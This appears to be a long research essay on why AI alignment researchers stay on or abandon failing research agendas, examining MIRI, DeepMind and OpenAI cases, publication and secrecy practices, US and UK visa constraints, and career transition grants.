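Kokotajlo had considered leaving before OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023 and regretted having waited. Before May 2024, staff who left also faced the exit agreements that put their vested equity at risk. He thought opinion inside the company depended on what the majority believed and on people's incentives. If he is right, self-interest and belief are hard to separate even in principle, because people may sincerely come to believe what suits them. As a critic of the company, he may have been too quick to explain his former colleagues' views this way.

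### Comparing the three groups

| | MIRI | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What changed** | Leaders no longer expected results in time | The team's main method did badly in tests | Staff thought safety was losing priority |
| **Left the organization** | Yes | No, the team stayed | Nearly half of about 30 people |
| **Left the agenda** | No, in the case of Demski, Eisenstat and Garrabrant | Gave up full reverse-engineering but still studies models' internals | Some continued similar work; unknown for most |
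| **Time without pay** | Over a month for Demski, possibly much longer; unknown for the others | None for those who stayed | Unknown |
| **Skills reused** | Nearly all | Most, except expertise in improving autoencoders | Probably many, for those who joined other safety groups |

The table gives mixed support to the idea that transferable skills make it easier to give up an agenda. The mathematicians kept theirs through a period of uncertain funding, while the DeepMind team dropped its main method and then its larger aim. But the OpenAI researchers probably had transferable skills too, and those skills helped some of them leave the company and continue similar work elsewhere.

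Soares and Yudkowsky at MIRI are also hard to fit into this explanation. They had done agent-foundations research, so they presumably had many of the same specific skills as the team, yet they lost confidence in it before the team did. However, they had senior posts at an organization that was turning to public communication, so they could abandon the research without looking for work. Their outside option was much better than Demski's, even if their mathematical skills were no more transferable than his.

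Interpretability researchers with similar skills also reached different decisions. DeepMind gave lower priority to autoencoders, which are models that separate a network's overlapping concepts. Anthropic was still recruiting engineers to train them afterward. Its team may have had better results or different aims. Either way, being able to work elsewhere didn't lead both groups to drop the method.

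### Conviction, management and money

Whether researchers still believed in their agenda could explain much of what the three groups did. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reports that Nanda now considers the most ambitious vision of interpretability "probably dead". Such a change of mind is a good reason for a researcher to change his work, however transferable his skills are. The former MIRI researchers apparently still thought their questions were worth answering. At least one MIRI employee also still respected the work. In a discussion of MIRI's later fundraiser (MIRI, 2025), the employee, speaking personally, called the agent-foundations team a "slam dunk at the time".

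The advice Demski received is harder to interpret. His friends may have told him to continue because they thought agent foundations was important, or because they thought he would be much less productive at anything else. If it was the second reason, his specific skills kept him on the agenda by making it the sensible choice, and he may not have overrated its prospects.

The DeepMind team could also get a clear answer from an experiment, whereas no similar test could have shown Demski that his theory of trust between agents was hopeless. Experimental skills are both more transferable and more likely to produce quick results, so these cases can't show which of these advantages made it easier to change direction.

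Managers made some of the decisions. At MIRI, the leaders lost hope and the researchers carried on elsewhere. At DeepMind, Nanda, the team's leader, argued publicly for the change. A member of his team who still believed in full reverse-engineering might have gone along with it because that was easier than finding another job. An outsider would then count that person among those who gave up the agenda willingly.

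Funding may matter as much as skill. Small grants and donations kept Demski's agenda going until a large funder appeared. If he had found no funding for 2025, he might have taken a job in machine learning, and his case would have seemed to show that mathematicians can leave an agenda. Google kept paying for the DeepMind researchers' work when they changed direction, so they never had to choose between their agenda and their income.

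Three cases would prove very little even if they all fitted the theory. If exactly one of the three groups was going to drop its agenda for reasons unrelated to skill, there would be a two-in-three chance that it was one of the two groups with mainly experimental skills. Counting each group's members separately wouldn't add much evidence, because they shared an employer and circumstances.

These cases are also well known because somebody chose to write about them. The DeepMind team had a new approach to recommend, Demski needed donors, and Kokotajlo wanted to warn people about OpenAI. A mathematician who quietly became a programmer, or a team that ignored its bad results, would have had less reason to publish an account. A study that included such people would have to start with the complete staff lists of several alignment groups, from before anyone knew which agendas would end, and follow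 everyone on them.

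## Publication habits and the way back into universities

A university is one of the few employers outside alignment that might want a theorist for her mathematics. But the people hiring have probably never worked with her, so they have to judge her from a written record.

A hiring committee usually looks at an applicant's papers, how often other researchers cite them, letters from established academics, and teaching experience. Few members will know the applicant's speciality well, so they rely partly on peer review, in which a journal or conference asks independent experts whether a paper deserves publication. Reviewers miss errors and reject good work, but their approval gives the committee some reason to take an unfamiliar result seriously. Fred Gilman had a long record of peer-reviewed work when the Texas collider closed, and a university soon hired him.

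### Where alignment research appears

Alignment researchers publish much of their work in places that a university committee may not know how to assess. Many write on LessWrong or on the Alignment Forum, a related site for alignment research that officially launched in October 2018. Its founders wanted the field's leading researchers to discuss new ideas there and wanted to help newcomers enter the field, according to EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*. Anthropic's interpretability team publishes much of its research in a series on its website. Other researchers post preprints on arXiv, a free archive that doesn't peer-review papers, and some write only internal notes.

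Nobody seems to have published figures on what share of each agenda's work reaches peer review. The share is probably higher for interpretability and evaluations than for agent foundations, because machine-learning conferences regularly accept experiments on models. *An Alignment Journal*, which sets out plans for a new journal, argues that these conferences favour short-term improvements in AI capabilities over long-term conceptual understanding. Traditional journals cover more subjects, but their editors often don't know the alignment literature or the problems it addresses.

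Progress in agent foundations is also hard to publish. In MIRI's *2018 Update*, Nate Soares, then its executive director, complained that no AI venue would accept a paper whose main claim was that its authors were now a little less confused. A good definition often sounds obvious once stated, so it rarely looks impressive. Soares apologized that his own academic papers had poorly explained what had originally confused him.

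### The case for publishing informally

Forum posts are faster to publish than peer-reviewed papers. A commenter on David Krueger's *Publish or perish*, a post that urges alignment researchers to make their work readable to academics, had moved from neuroscience to LessWrong and described waiting for peer review as "an insane slowdown on the exchange of ideas". A forum post can also reach the few people who already understand a problem, without pages of introduction for everyone else.

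Writing for reviewers takes time away from research. Another commenter thought that aiming for machine-learning conferences could halve some people's research output, or worse, if it also changed which problems they chose. Many academics also split results into several papers or chase fashionable topics to improve their publication records.

Someone replied that a clear paper mostly benefits other people, so researchers who consider only how publishing affects themselves will publish too little. They also warned that without a critical reviewer, authors can easily mistake duplicated or half-finished work for progress. Both commenters could be right about different people. A researcher with a few close collaborators who read everything she writes may gain little from reviewers, while someone working alone could waste a year on a problem that statisticians solved decades ago.

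### MIRI's policy of not publishing by default

Some researchers have also held back work because they feared it would help others build dangerous AI. MIRI went furthest. In November 2018, Soares announced that it would keep most of its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called MIRI the first organization to stop openly publishing all its findings.

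Soares explained the risk with two mathematical examples. Interval arithmetic tracks how large the rounding errors in a calculation could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so an alignment result of that kind would be safe to share. Probability theory, by contrast, helped researchers invent modern machine learning, although nobody could have foreseen this from the theory alone. Soares thought it was very hard to tell in advance which kind of result MIRI had, and favoured long delays before releasing anything.

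Soares also thought the policy would speed up the research. MIRI's researchers had been avoiding some ideas because they didn't yet know whether those ideas were dangerous. They reported thinking more freely in closed rooms, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared without a later decision. Soares compared MIRI's unfinished work to the journals of the physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell reduced the ideas to a few equations. He accepted that secrecy would make it harder to work with outside researchers who cared about the same problems.

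When Abram Demski lost his job at MIRI in 2024, he wrote that secret work had left him feeling somewhat burned out. Staff had assumed that something would happen if they found a good enough idea, but he was never sure what. He believed secret research was significantly slower because it lacked the feedback that public research gets. He still thought some work should stay private, mainly work that could make AI dangerously capable.

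Soares and Demski each reported impressions, and neither could compare MIRI with a similar group that had published everything. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the policy would at least generate data about its consequences. But secrecy makes those data hard to collect. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* says that, in some areas, nobody outside MIRI knows what its researchers tried or why it failed. A funder can't use those failures to judge an agenda, and other groups may repeat them.

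MIRI's secrecy policy could also damage a researcher's career, even if it was right for MIRI's mission. A researcher who leaves after six years of secret work can't show a hiring committee what she proved, and her former colleagues may be able to praise only her general ability. Demski and his colleagues were in a somewhat better position, because MIRI never kept all its work secret. For example, Scott Garrabrant released two mathematical frameworks in 2021 that Demski later used in a paper.

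The more a researcher fears that her ideas are dangerous, the less she will publish and the fewer jobs she will be able to get elsewhere. The conviction that keeps her loyal to the agenda can therefore also make it harder for her to leave.

### Unpublished work as a moat

Krueger suggested, in what he called a cynical aside, that not publishing creates a "moat" around a person's research. Others who want to work on the subject have to talk to her, and stronger researchers are less likely to take it up and make her work obsolete. Shleifer and Vishny described a similar entrenchment among company managers.

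Several readers disagreed. One pointed out that anyone can follow a link to the Alignment Forum, whereas many journals charge for access and print papers in a more cryptic style. Another thought it much more likely that researchers found academic writing boring and exaggerated the burden to themselves, or that the burden really was too great. Krueger answered that he meant people were protecting themselves from competition, whether or not they intended to, and that he wasn't accusing anyone of bad motives. He said more competition would push them to write clearly.

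The moat explanation is more plausible for internal notes than for forum posts, which competitors can read as soon as they appear. One reader wondered whether somebody could make it their job to turn the best forum posts into papers. Researchers' reactions to such an offer could help separate the motives, since someone who merely disliked formatting and dealing with reviewers should welcome the help, while someone who wanted to keep competitors away would have reason to refuse it.

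Even a researcher with no wish for a moat may put off writing papers while her job seems safe. Suppose three reviewed papers would take her 300 hours, which she values at $50 an hour, or $15,000. If her agenda ended, those papers would raise her chance of a university post from 5% to 25%. The post would be worth $60,000 a year more to her than her next best option, and she is planning for five years. The papers are then worth

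0.20 × $60,000 × 5 = $60,000

if the agenda ends, and nothing to her career if it doesn't. Writing them pays only if she thinks the chance of its ending is above 25%. At 10% she would sensibly decide not to bother.

As in Lazear's model of training, the people who felt safest are then the least prepared, and they can't catch up quickly. For its 2026 conference, AAAI, an association of AI researchers, set a deadline of 1 August 2025 for full papers on alignment and announced final decisions fourteen weeks later, on 8 November. A researcher who started writing when her salary stopped might wait most of a year for her first reviewed paper, even if the reviewers accepted it.

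### Turning informal work into papers

The easiest step is to put a forum post on arXiv, where academics are more likely to find and cite it. Readers of Krueger's post disagreed about how easy this was. Some believed that arXiv's moderators didn't want such work, while others thought the moderators had mainly rejected hastily converted posts. One commenter had helped turn two pieces of informal work into preprints. Both needed substantial rewriting and expansion, but he thought the effort was clearly worthwhile. A preprint hasn't been peer reviewed, however, so a hiring committee still lacks a reviewer's judgement of the work.

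Workshops at machine-learning conferences offer some review and an audience. But according to *An Alignment Journal*, they filter poorly for quality, cost a lot to attend and don't provide the formal publications that careers depend on. *Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker* notes that a 2026 alignment workshop at one such conference, ICML, accepted works in progress and was non-archival. Authors can usually publish a fuller version of a non-archival workshop paper elsewhere, so a workshop may be a useful first step.

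Alignment researchers have begun to create their own venues. ODYSSEY, held in 2025, was the second conference in the ILIAD series. *Announcing ILIAD2* described it as a mathematical conference for more than 100 people, with peer-reviewed proceedings. The organizers offered reviewers $200 for a useful report and $400 for an excellent one, plus $100 for one reviewer to write a public summary, for a total of about $850 a paper. The papers they accepted include a study of when random neural networks behave like random functions, a model of how general abilities emerge in larger AI systems, and Demski's second paper on trust between agents.

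Daniel Herrmann's public summary of Demski's paper shows how such a review could help an outsider. Herrmann explains that Demski defines when a decision problem is fair, then proves conditions under which an agent would not want to modify itself. He warns that the theorems rely on strong assumptions and that readers hoping for new mathematics may find the proofs "anticlimactic". He thinks the paper's contribution is to make the concepts clearer. A mathematics department might count such proofs against an applicant, but a department interested in decision theory might want work that clarifies concepts.

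The people behind the ODYSSEY proceedings experiment also planned a permanent journal. *The Alignment Journal*, a 2026 announcement of the journal's editors and scope, lists advisers including Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, and Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Their reputations may reassure a committee that has never heard of the journal. When the announcement came out, the editors were only beginning to invite selected authors to submit papers, and they planned to open submissions to everyone in October.

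| | Review before publication | What an applicant can show |
|---|---|---|
| **Forum post** | None, and comments vary greatly in depth | A web page |
| **arXiv preprint** | None by outside experts | A paper that academics can find and cite |
| **Conference workshop** | Some, of uneven quality | Usually no formal publication |
| **AAAI's 2026 conference** | Full peer review | A paper at an established conference |
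| **ODYSSEY proceedings** | Paid expert reviewers | A reviewed paper at a new conference |
| **Alignment Journal** | Paid expert reviewers planned | Nothing yet for most researchers |

The journal should help theorists most. Its editors want theorems, formal frameworks and precise conceptual arguments, and they list agent foundations among the subjects they welcome. They will decline interpretability papers that only report findings from a model, as well as evaluations with no theoretical advance. Such papers already have an outlet in machine-learning conferences. Someone who has mostly written essays about the direction of the field will gain less, because the editors will also decline position papers without a strong technical or conceptual contribution.

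The journal is also meant to publish negative results, including failed attempts to formalize an idea, if the author can explain why they failed. If universities come to respect the journal, a theorist could end a failed line of work and still have a publication from it, so she would lose less by admitting the failure. Secret work is still excluded, because every submission must already be public as a preprint.

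Demski has done much of what he planned in 2024, which was to write more on the forums, hold some of his research calls in public and perhaps write academic papers. He has two conference papers, and *Understanding Trust project update* reports that he wrote a post every day in November 2025 and recorded most meetings of a project with four mentees. He disliked listening to himself, and had put only two of the recordings online by January 2026. Two of the mentees co-authored his first paper on trust, so they now have a reviewed publication too.

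### Whom an informal record ties most

An alignment researcher may lose little within the field by not publishing papers. Employers there trust a colleague's direct experience of a candidate more than a list of papers, and a widely read forum post can bring a candidate to their attention. One commenter on Krueger's post, who worked partly on neuroscience, had written no peer-reviewed papers in two years of full-time alignment research. He was confident that more neuroscientists knew his ideas than if he had spent that time on papers. When he contacted researchers whose papers he had read closely, they sometimes said he might be the first outsider to read their work that closely.

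Another commenter replied that he had a doctorate and was unusually active in seeking people out. Early-career researchers without either advantage would struggle to get academics to take them seriously. Publishing informally can also leave researchers with a thin publication record and no experience of writing for reviewers, which may be hard to learn later.

An interpretability engineer can do without papers more easily, because a software company can give her a programming test. A mathematician who finished a doctorate and published before joining an alignment group can rely on that older record, although it loses value over time. A theorist who joined a small, private group straight after her first degree probably has the fewest options for leaving. She has no papers, code or teaching record, and the few people who know how good she is all work on the same agenda.

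## Visa rules and career transition grants

A foreign researcher may be unable to accept a new job because her right to live in the country often depends on the job she already has. This makes it harder for her to leave, however transferable her skills are. Career transition grants make leaving easier by paying people while they retrain or look for work, but they rarely solve the problem for someone whose visa requires a job, because a grant isn't employment.

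### Moving an H-1B to another employer

The H-1B is the main US work visa for graduates in specialized jobs. The employer applies by sending US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) a petition that names the worker and describes the job.

According to the U.S. Department of Labor, an H-1B worker can start a new job as soon as the new employer files its own petition. She doesn't need to wait for a decision or get her old employer's permission. Temple University's *Explanation Of Portability* adds that she doesn't have to hold H-1B status at that moment, as long as her stay is authorized. But if USCIS refuses the petition, she has to stop work and may not be able to return to her old job, so a cautious researcher would wait for approval before resigning.

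Workers on visas take less risk by staying with their current employer. When that employer asks to extend a worker's visa and the facts haven't changed, officers generally have to respect the earlier approval, as Mint's *H-1B, L-1 visa extensions may face greater scrutiny* (2026) explains. This doesn't apply when a new employer files. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) proposed removing the requirement to respect earlier approvals, and estimated that officers would ask for more evidence in about 6,000 more cases a year, out of some 208,000.

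H-1B rules tie a researcher to an employer rather than to a research agenda. An interpretability engineer can usually move to her company's evaluation team without a new petition, provided her duties still fit the job described in the original petition. If she joins an interpretability team at another organization, she keeps her agenda but needs a new petition. Like unvested equity, an H-1B therefore makes it easier for her employer to move her to a different agenda, unless she would lose her job when the current one closed.

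### Sixty days to find a job

When an H-1B job ends early, the worker may normally stay in the United States for up to 60 days, but she can't work during that time unless a new employer files for her. Mondaq's *DHS Proposes Eliminating The 60-Day Grace Period For Foreign Workers* (2026) gives the example of a worker with 25 days left in her authorized stay, who gets only those 25 days. Officials can also shorten the period or refuse it.

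The deadline hurts specialists most. Suppose an interpretability engineer has an 8% chance each week of finding an employer who will file a petition, while an agent-foundations mathematician has a 3% chance.

| | Chance of success within 8 weeks | Chance of success within 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| **Interpretability engineer** | 49% | 89% |
| **Mathematician** | 22% | 55% |

A citizen with the mathematician's skills could live on savings and keep looking for a job for six months, but on an H-1B the mathematician would probably have to leave the country or find another basis for staying.

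Some laid-off workers wrongly assume they must leave the United States within 60 days, USCIS wrote in *Options for Nonimmigrant Workers Following Termination of Employment* (2025), a page it has since archived as out of date. A worker can apply to change to visitor or student status, for example, or to a spouse's status if the spouse has a suitable visa. Visitor status gives her more time but doesn't let her work.

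An employer that closes a research agenda can help a researcher on a work visa by giving her paid notice. The 60-day grace period usually starts after the last day for which the company pays her a salary, so two months of paid notice would roughly double her time to search for a job. Paying her the same amount as a lump sum after she leaves might not extend that time at all.

In September 2026 DHS proposed abolishing the 60-day grace period. A worker with no other permission to stay would lose her status the day after her job ended. According to the official abstract, reproduced in NoticeWatch's *Eliminating the Discretionary 60-Day Grace Period* (2026), this would restore the direct link between a worker's status and the job that justified it. DHS also wants to reduce its workload, because it may have had to check whether the grace period applied in more than 1.9 million filings since late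 2017.

Patrick Shen, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, replied in *Comment on NPRM to Eliminate Post-Termination Grace Period for Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2026) that DHS hadn't shown how much work the proposal would save. Shen argued that many workers would rush to apply for visitor status, so USCIS would have to decide two linked applications instead of one. The Chamber represents employers who want to hire these workers, but the objection doesn't depend on that interest. The comment period ended on 10 November, and DHS had not issued a final rule when El Cronista published *Foreign workers who lose their jobs in the U.S* (2026).

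Without the grace period, a researcher could still leave safely by arranging her next visa petition before she resigned. She could not prepare this way if her employer ended the agenda without warning or dismissed her for criticizing it. She could then lose her right to stay in the country, as well as her salary, for speaking up.

It is hard to say how many people now use the 60 days to find work. According to National Herald's *US proposes ending 60-day grace period for H-1B workers after job loss*, DHS counted 328,758 workers who lost their jobs or changed employer between the 2021 and 2025 financial years, and found a new employer's petition for only 5.77% of them, or about 19,000 people. This doesn't show that the other 94% failed to find another job. The total includes people who moved voluntarily, and nearly all the workers held H-1Bs, so anyone who moved to another H-1B job should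 have had a petition. DHS may therefore have counted only some kinds of petition.

### From a university or nonprofit to a company

The United States limits new H-1B visas to 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees from American universities. Universities, nonprofit research organizations and government research bodies are exempt from this cap, so they can petition at any time of year for as many researchers as they want.

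To be exempt from the H-1B cap, an alignment nonprofit must show that research is a fundamental part of its work or that it has a suitable tie to a university. Companies such as Anthropic and Goodfire are subject to the cap.

The exemption from the H-1B cap belongs to the employer, so a researcher loses it when she leaves. If she came straight to an exempt nonprofit, she hasn't been counted against the cap, and a company subject to it can't simply take over her H-1B. It has to enter her in the yearly selection, normally held in March for jobs starting in October. Suppose her agenda closes in April, just after that year's selection. The company can enter her the following March, and if USCIS selects her, she can start that October, 18 months after the closure. If she isn't selected, the company may have to enter her again the next year.

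Two researchers with identical skills at the same cap-exempt nonprofit may not be able to move to a company equally quickly. One who worked for a company before joining the nonprofit may already have a place under the H-1B cap, in which case he can usually move back to a company at once. Another exempt employer could hire either of them without delay. A researcher who keeps a part-time post at an exempt employer can often add a second job at a company and so move gradually.

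Until recently, USCIS chose among H-1B registrations at random. A rule DHS issued in December 2025 gives more weight to better-paid jobs. The government sorts salaries into four levels for each occupation and area, and a job gets one entry in the draw at the lowest level and four at the highest. If each entry had an independent 15% chance, the chance of selection would be 15% at the lowest level and about 48% at the highest. Hindustan Times' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee for another year despite ongoing legal battle* (2026) reports that registrations fell by nearly 40% after the rule was issued.

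This helps experienced engineers at frontier labs. A theorist who needs a visa to take a junior engineering post and change research agendas may get only one or two entries.

A separate rule would raise the wage levels. The version proposed in March 2026 would start the second level at the 52nd percentile of pay for the occupation and area instead of the 34th, and the third at the 70th instead of the 50th, according to Hindustan Times' *H-1B, green card applicants may face potential wage hikes* (2026). A researcher paid at the 60th percentile would then get two entries instead of three. In the example, her chance would drop from 39% to 28%, though the real fall might be smaller because other applicants would lose entries too. The final rule was under review in November 2026, and the government had not disclosed its wage levels.

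In September 2026 President Trump ordered officials to consider an employer's recent or planned layoffs of American workers when reviewing its H-1B applications. A lab that laid off American workers when it closed one research team might then find it harder to sponsor a foreign researcher for the next.

### The $100,000 charge

In September 2025, Trump imposed a $100,000 charge on new H-1B petitions for certain workers outside the United States. Employers had usually paid about $2,000 to $5,000 in fees, according to Pavithran's *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order*. A federal court in Massachusetts struck down the charge as an unlawful tax in June 2026, and an appeals court refused to suspend that ruling the next month (Reuters, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, 2026).

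Trump nevertheless extended the charge in September until September 2027, but a second federal court, in California, blocked the extension too. USCIS began approving some petitions without the payment in October, according to NDTV Profit's *More H-1B Visa Curbs?* (2026), but it handled them unevenly. USCIS still couldn't collect the charge in mid-November, according to Legal 500's *Nora Katz Outlines H-1B Fee Considerations For Healthcare Employers* (2026). The government has appealed both rulings, so the charge could return.

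Even then, most researchers already working in the United States wouldn't incur the $100,000 H-1B fee by changing jobs. Petitions to extend or change the status of someone already in the country are exempt, according to Mondaq's *Presidential Proclamation Extends $100K H-1B Fee* (2026). But if DHS abolished the grace period, a researcher might have to go home before finding a new employer. The new employer's petition could then incur the fee, depending on what visa she still held and when an employer had last petitioned for her.

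A newer proposal, *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), would affect people inside the country. DHS proposed in August 2026 to charge $103,265 for every petition that counts towards the cap, to help pay for the immigration system. Employers exempt from the cap wouldn't pay the fee. A company hiring a researcher from a university probably would, because she would be taking a place under the cap for the first time. Whether the fee would apply to someone moving between two companies is less clear, because the proposal isn't explicit about workers whom USCIS has already counted, according to Mondaq's *DHS Proposes $103,265 Additional Fee For H-1B Cap-Subject Petitions* (2026).

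If the court rulings were overturned and DHS adopted the new fee, a company could owe $203,265 for one hire from abroad. A frontier lab might pay that for an experienced interpretability engineer, but a small company almost certainly wouldn't pay it for a theorist who needed a year of retraining.

### Permits that belong to the person

The O-1, a US visa for people with extraordinary ability, has no yearly cap, so a company can use it to hire a university researcher who would otherwise have to wait for the H-1B selection. It still requires a petition from an employer or agent, and a researcher who changes employer normally has to wait for approval before starting the new job.

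She also has to prove her ability with either a major international prize or at least three kinds of evidence from a list that includes scholarly articles, original contributions of major significance, high pay and judging other people's work. A researcher who has published mainly on forums may struggle for the same reason that she struggles with a university committee. Reviewing papers for a conference could give her one kind of evidence.

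In Britain, a Skilled Worker visa is tied to a particular job with an approved sponsor. Someone who wants to change employer has to apply again and wait for permission before starting, which is stricter than the American rule for H-1B workers. If the job ends, the government usually shortens the visa to 60 days.

A researcher with a Global Talent visa can change employer, work for herself or stop working for a while without asking permission. To qualify, she needs an eligible prize or an endorsement, which for scientists comes from bodies such as the Royal Society.

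| | What she needs before starting a new job | When her job ends | Living on a research grant alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **H-1B** | A petition filed by the new employer | Up to 60 days | No |
| **O-1** | An approved petition from an employer or agent | Up to 60 days | Usually not |
| **UK Skilled Worker** | A new sponsor and approval of a new application | Usually 60 days | No |
| **UK Global Talent** | Nothing | Her visa continues | Yes |

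The researchers who would benefit most from a Global Talent visa may be the least able to get one. A well-known founder of an agenda could probably find both an endorser and another job. A junior theorist with two years of unpublished work has a greater need for the freedom to change jobs, but less evidence to show an endorser.

### Sponsorship, mobility and pay

Jennifer Hunt's *How Restricted is the Job Mobility of Skilled Temporary Work Visa Holders?* (2017) used a large survey of American graduates to measure how often people on work visas changed employers. They did so voluntarily about as often as similar native workers. But moves jumped when they received permanent residence, and Hunt estimated that waiting for it had reduced their mobility by about a fifth.

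The wait for a green card may restrict people more than the H-1B itself. Employers usually sponsor the green card too, and someone who leaves at the wrong stage may need the next employer to repeat much of the process. People born in India can wait many years because green cards are limited by country of birth. Leaving a disappointing agenda could put their application at risk, while a colleague born in France might have had a green card for years.

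Being tied to an employer seems to reduce pay as well. Mukhopadhyay and Oxborrow, in *The Value of an Employment-Based Green Card* (2012), estimated that permanent residence raised the pay of employer-sponsored workers by $11,860 a year. This fits the bargaining models, since a green card makes outside offers easier to accept. It also opens jobs that require permanent residence or citizenship, so some of the gain may come from access to those jobs rather than from bargaining.

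A 2011 legal change in the United Arab Emirates gives a cleaner comparison. It let migrant workers move to a new employer when their contracts expired, without the old employer's permission. Naidu, Nyarko and Wang (2016), in *Monopsony Power in Migrant Labor Markets*, found that the workers' earnings rose and more of them changed employer. Yet firms kept more of their workers overall, because fewer left the country. Firms also wanted fewer new recruits from abroad and paid them less. Most of these migrants did low-paid work, whereas a mathematician with savings and a doctorate has other ways to resist a bad offer.

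Green card dates, like vesting dates, could help separate self-interest from belief. A green card's arrival date depends largely on birthplace and government delays, and hardly at all on whether an agenda is working. A study could survey researchers anonymously before and after they got permanent residence, and compare them with colleagues still waiting. The sample at any one alignment group would be very small, but several frontier labs together might have enough people.

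### Grants for newcomers and grants for specialists

The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants for work on risks from AI and other threats to humanity's future. It funds organizations and individuals, and individuals can apply for a salary while they study or do independent research, usually for some months and at most about a year. According to its own payout report, the fund made about 140 grants in the eleven months to March 2024, totaling a little over $5 million, or just under $40,000 each on average. It accepted roughly one application in five. These totals cover all its grants, including projects unrelated to changing careers.

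Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, has offered career development and transition funding to people at any career stage who want to work on reducing global catastrophic risks. The funding covered graduate study, unpaid internships, self-study and time to explore a new direction.

Both funders mostly help people enter a field. Obvious candidates include a software engineer who wants six months to learn interpretability and a physics student who needs to pay for a master's degree. An alignment researcher with ten years on one agenda could apply under the same terms, but she already knows the field and has a reputation in it. She needs time to become useful on a second agenda, and her salary is probably higher than a student's, so a grant of the usual size would cover fewer months.

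Some grants help specialists stay on an agenda. The money that Abram Demski raised after leaving MIRI, for example, made it easier to leave the organization but not the agenda. In biomedicine, the targeted calls for proposals that Myers studied paid established scientists to change subject, but through ordinary project grants. An alignment funder could similarly set aside money for experienced people who want to end one line of work and start another.

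A grant that helps a researcher leave alignment for a payments company might be money well spent if, like severance pay, it made specialists more willing to admit that their agenda had failed. Without that benefit, funders of work on AI risk have no obvious reason to support such a move. They would have to be careful about who decides on applications, because researchers would find it awkward to tell a programme officer who still supports their old agenda that it isn't working.

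### Judging whether the grants work

Nuño Sempere reviewed individual Long-Term Future Fund grantees in *2018-2019 Long Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021). He judged that roughly half of the grants he examined had gone as well as expected or better, and couldn't find enough information to judge a sizeable minority. Neither his review nor the MATS alumni survey followed rejected applicants, so neither shows what the people accepted would have done without the support.

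The cost per move can be much higher when a funder counts only the moves its grants caused. Suppose a funder gives 100 people $40,000 each to change agenda, and 70 of them are working on the new agenda two years later. The funder has spent about $57,000 per move. If 55 of 100 similar applicants moved without a grant, the grants account for only 15 of the 70 moves, at about $267,000 each.

Applicants whom a funder narrowly rejected would make a reasonable comparison group. The comparison might still mislead, because some would find money elsewhere, and rejection could discourage others from a move they would otherwise have made. A fund that makes 140 grants of many kinds in a year might also have too few close decisions to learn much from a single round. Several funders could pool their records, or choose by lottery among applicants they rated equally.

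Judging career transition grants only by how many recipients change agendas also counts mistaken moves as successes. A researcher who spends six months trying model evaluations, finds she is bad at them and returns to interpretability would count as a failure, even though she has learned something useful about her options outside interpretability.

### A gap in pay and a lasting loss

Suppose a researcher earns $120,000 a year when her agenda ends. She spends nine months finding another job, which costs her $90,000 in pay. The new job pays $100,000, because it doesn't use the skills she developed for the old agenda. If the difference lasts ten years, she loses another $200,000.

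A nine-month grant at her old salary would cover the $90,000. Whether it also reduced the $200,000 would depend on how she used the time. If she retrained well enough to earn $112,000 instead of $100,000, she would lose only $8,000 a year.

| | Lost during nine months | Lost over the next ten years | Grant | Left for her to bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No grant** | $90,000 | $200,000 | $0 | $290,000 |
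| **Grant, spent looking for work** | $90,000 | $200,000 | $90,000 | $200,000 |
| **Grant, spent retraining** | $90,000 | $80,000 | $90,000 | $80,000 |

The figure in the third row is correct only if retraining works, which is far from certain after nine months. The ten-year loss could also shrink by itself as she gained experience. If it started at $20,000 and fell by $2,000 every year, it would total $110,000, still more than the grant. None of these figures includes the value she placed on the old work, which a grant can't replace if she dislikes the new job.

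A researcher who expects a lasting loss of $200,000 from leaving her agenda may keep defending it even if a funder promises to support her between jobs. An interpretability engineer who could earn the same salary elsewhere would lose income only between jobs, so the same promise would remove nearly all her financial reason to stay. Transition grants are probably most useful to people who could already move fairly easily.

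Career transition grants are least useful to researchers on employer-sponsored visas. A grant normally doesn't come with an employer, so it can't support an H-1B petition, and a researcher whose job has ended may reach the end of her 60-day grace period before the funder decides on her application. On a UK Global Talent visa, she could accept the grant and start work the next day.

A funder could instead pay a university or nonprofit research organization to employ her, which would give her a salary while she learned the new agenda. Such a host is exempt from the H-1B cap, so it could petition for her at any time of year, though it would have to file within the 60 days. If she had never been counted against the cap, she would still have to be chosen in the yearly selection before she could move to a company full-time on an H-1B.
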